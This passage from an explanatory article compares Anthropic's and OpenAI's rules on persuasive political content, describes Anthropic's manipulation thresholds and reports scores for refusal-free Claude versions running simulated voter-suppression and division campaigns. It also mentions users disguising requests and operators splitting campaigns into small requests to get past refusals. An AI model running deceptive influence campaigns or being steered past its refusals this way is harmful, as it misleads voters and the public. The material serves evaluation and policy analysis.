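Giving researchers special access may be a better solution than changing the model's behavior. Anthropic lets organizations apply for access to a less restricted model if they work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. With a similar program, people who study disinformation wouldn't have to disguise their requests, as Lucas and colleagues did. Fewer honest users would then use the bypass, which would make its use more suspicious.

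### Which persuasion do the rules forbid?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models write openly persuasive political text, but their limits differ. Anthropic says its usage policy prohibits deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, and misleading information about how to vote, but allows other campaign material. Because these rules concern deception, they might allow an honest but manipulative letter to one voter, which OpenAI's October 2025 rule forbids.

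Neither approach settles what to do about a misleading article that contains only true statements and is written for a general audience. Anthropic's ban on deceptive campaigns could cover it, but the model would have to recognize the deception from the article alone. Requiring the model to make only true statements would not be enough, as the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o showed.

The companies also differ on whether persuasion is a severe risk that they should measure before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which governs its testing for the most serious dangers. The company said it would handle the risk through the *Model Spec*, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Critics objected that OpenAI had stopped tracking the danger just as models were becoming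 more persuasive.

Real campaigns give OpenAI's position some support, since most reached few people however good their text was. Investigations can also address the accounts and the distribution, which tests of a model before release can't do. But they begin only once someone is misusing the model. If a new version were far better at changing minds, the company might not find out until people were using it. There is some reason to worry about this, because most of the newer models had a stronger effect in the conspiracy experiments.

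Anthropic sets thresholds for what it calls harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. A model reaches the first tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work for a campaign that would normally take several skilled people. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and can also build trust with people and change their long-term beliefs without their noticing.

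The tests behind these thresholds use versions of Claude with little or no training to refuse, to measure what the model could do if its safety tuning failed completely. In the first round, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. By September the company had a harder test, in which the model runs a campaign for several simulated weeks on invented social networks that ban accounts and limit posting. In one scenario the goal is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it is to inflame divisions between groups. The table gives the median score, out of 32, over eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

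| Model without refusal training | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the second tier, but Anthropic classifies the result as inconclusive. The model came close to the maximum score, so the test can no longer distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the people the model was trying to influence, so success does not show that real people would trust the model or keep the beliefs it gave them.

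The ordinary versions, with their safety tuning intact, refused both scenarios. This suggests they would refuse an operator who asks for a whole campaign and states its purpose, but the operators in the companies' threat reports mostly asked for one translation, headline or batch of posts at a time.
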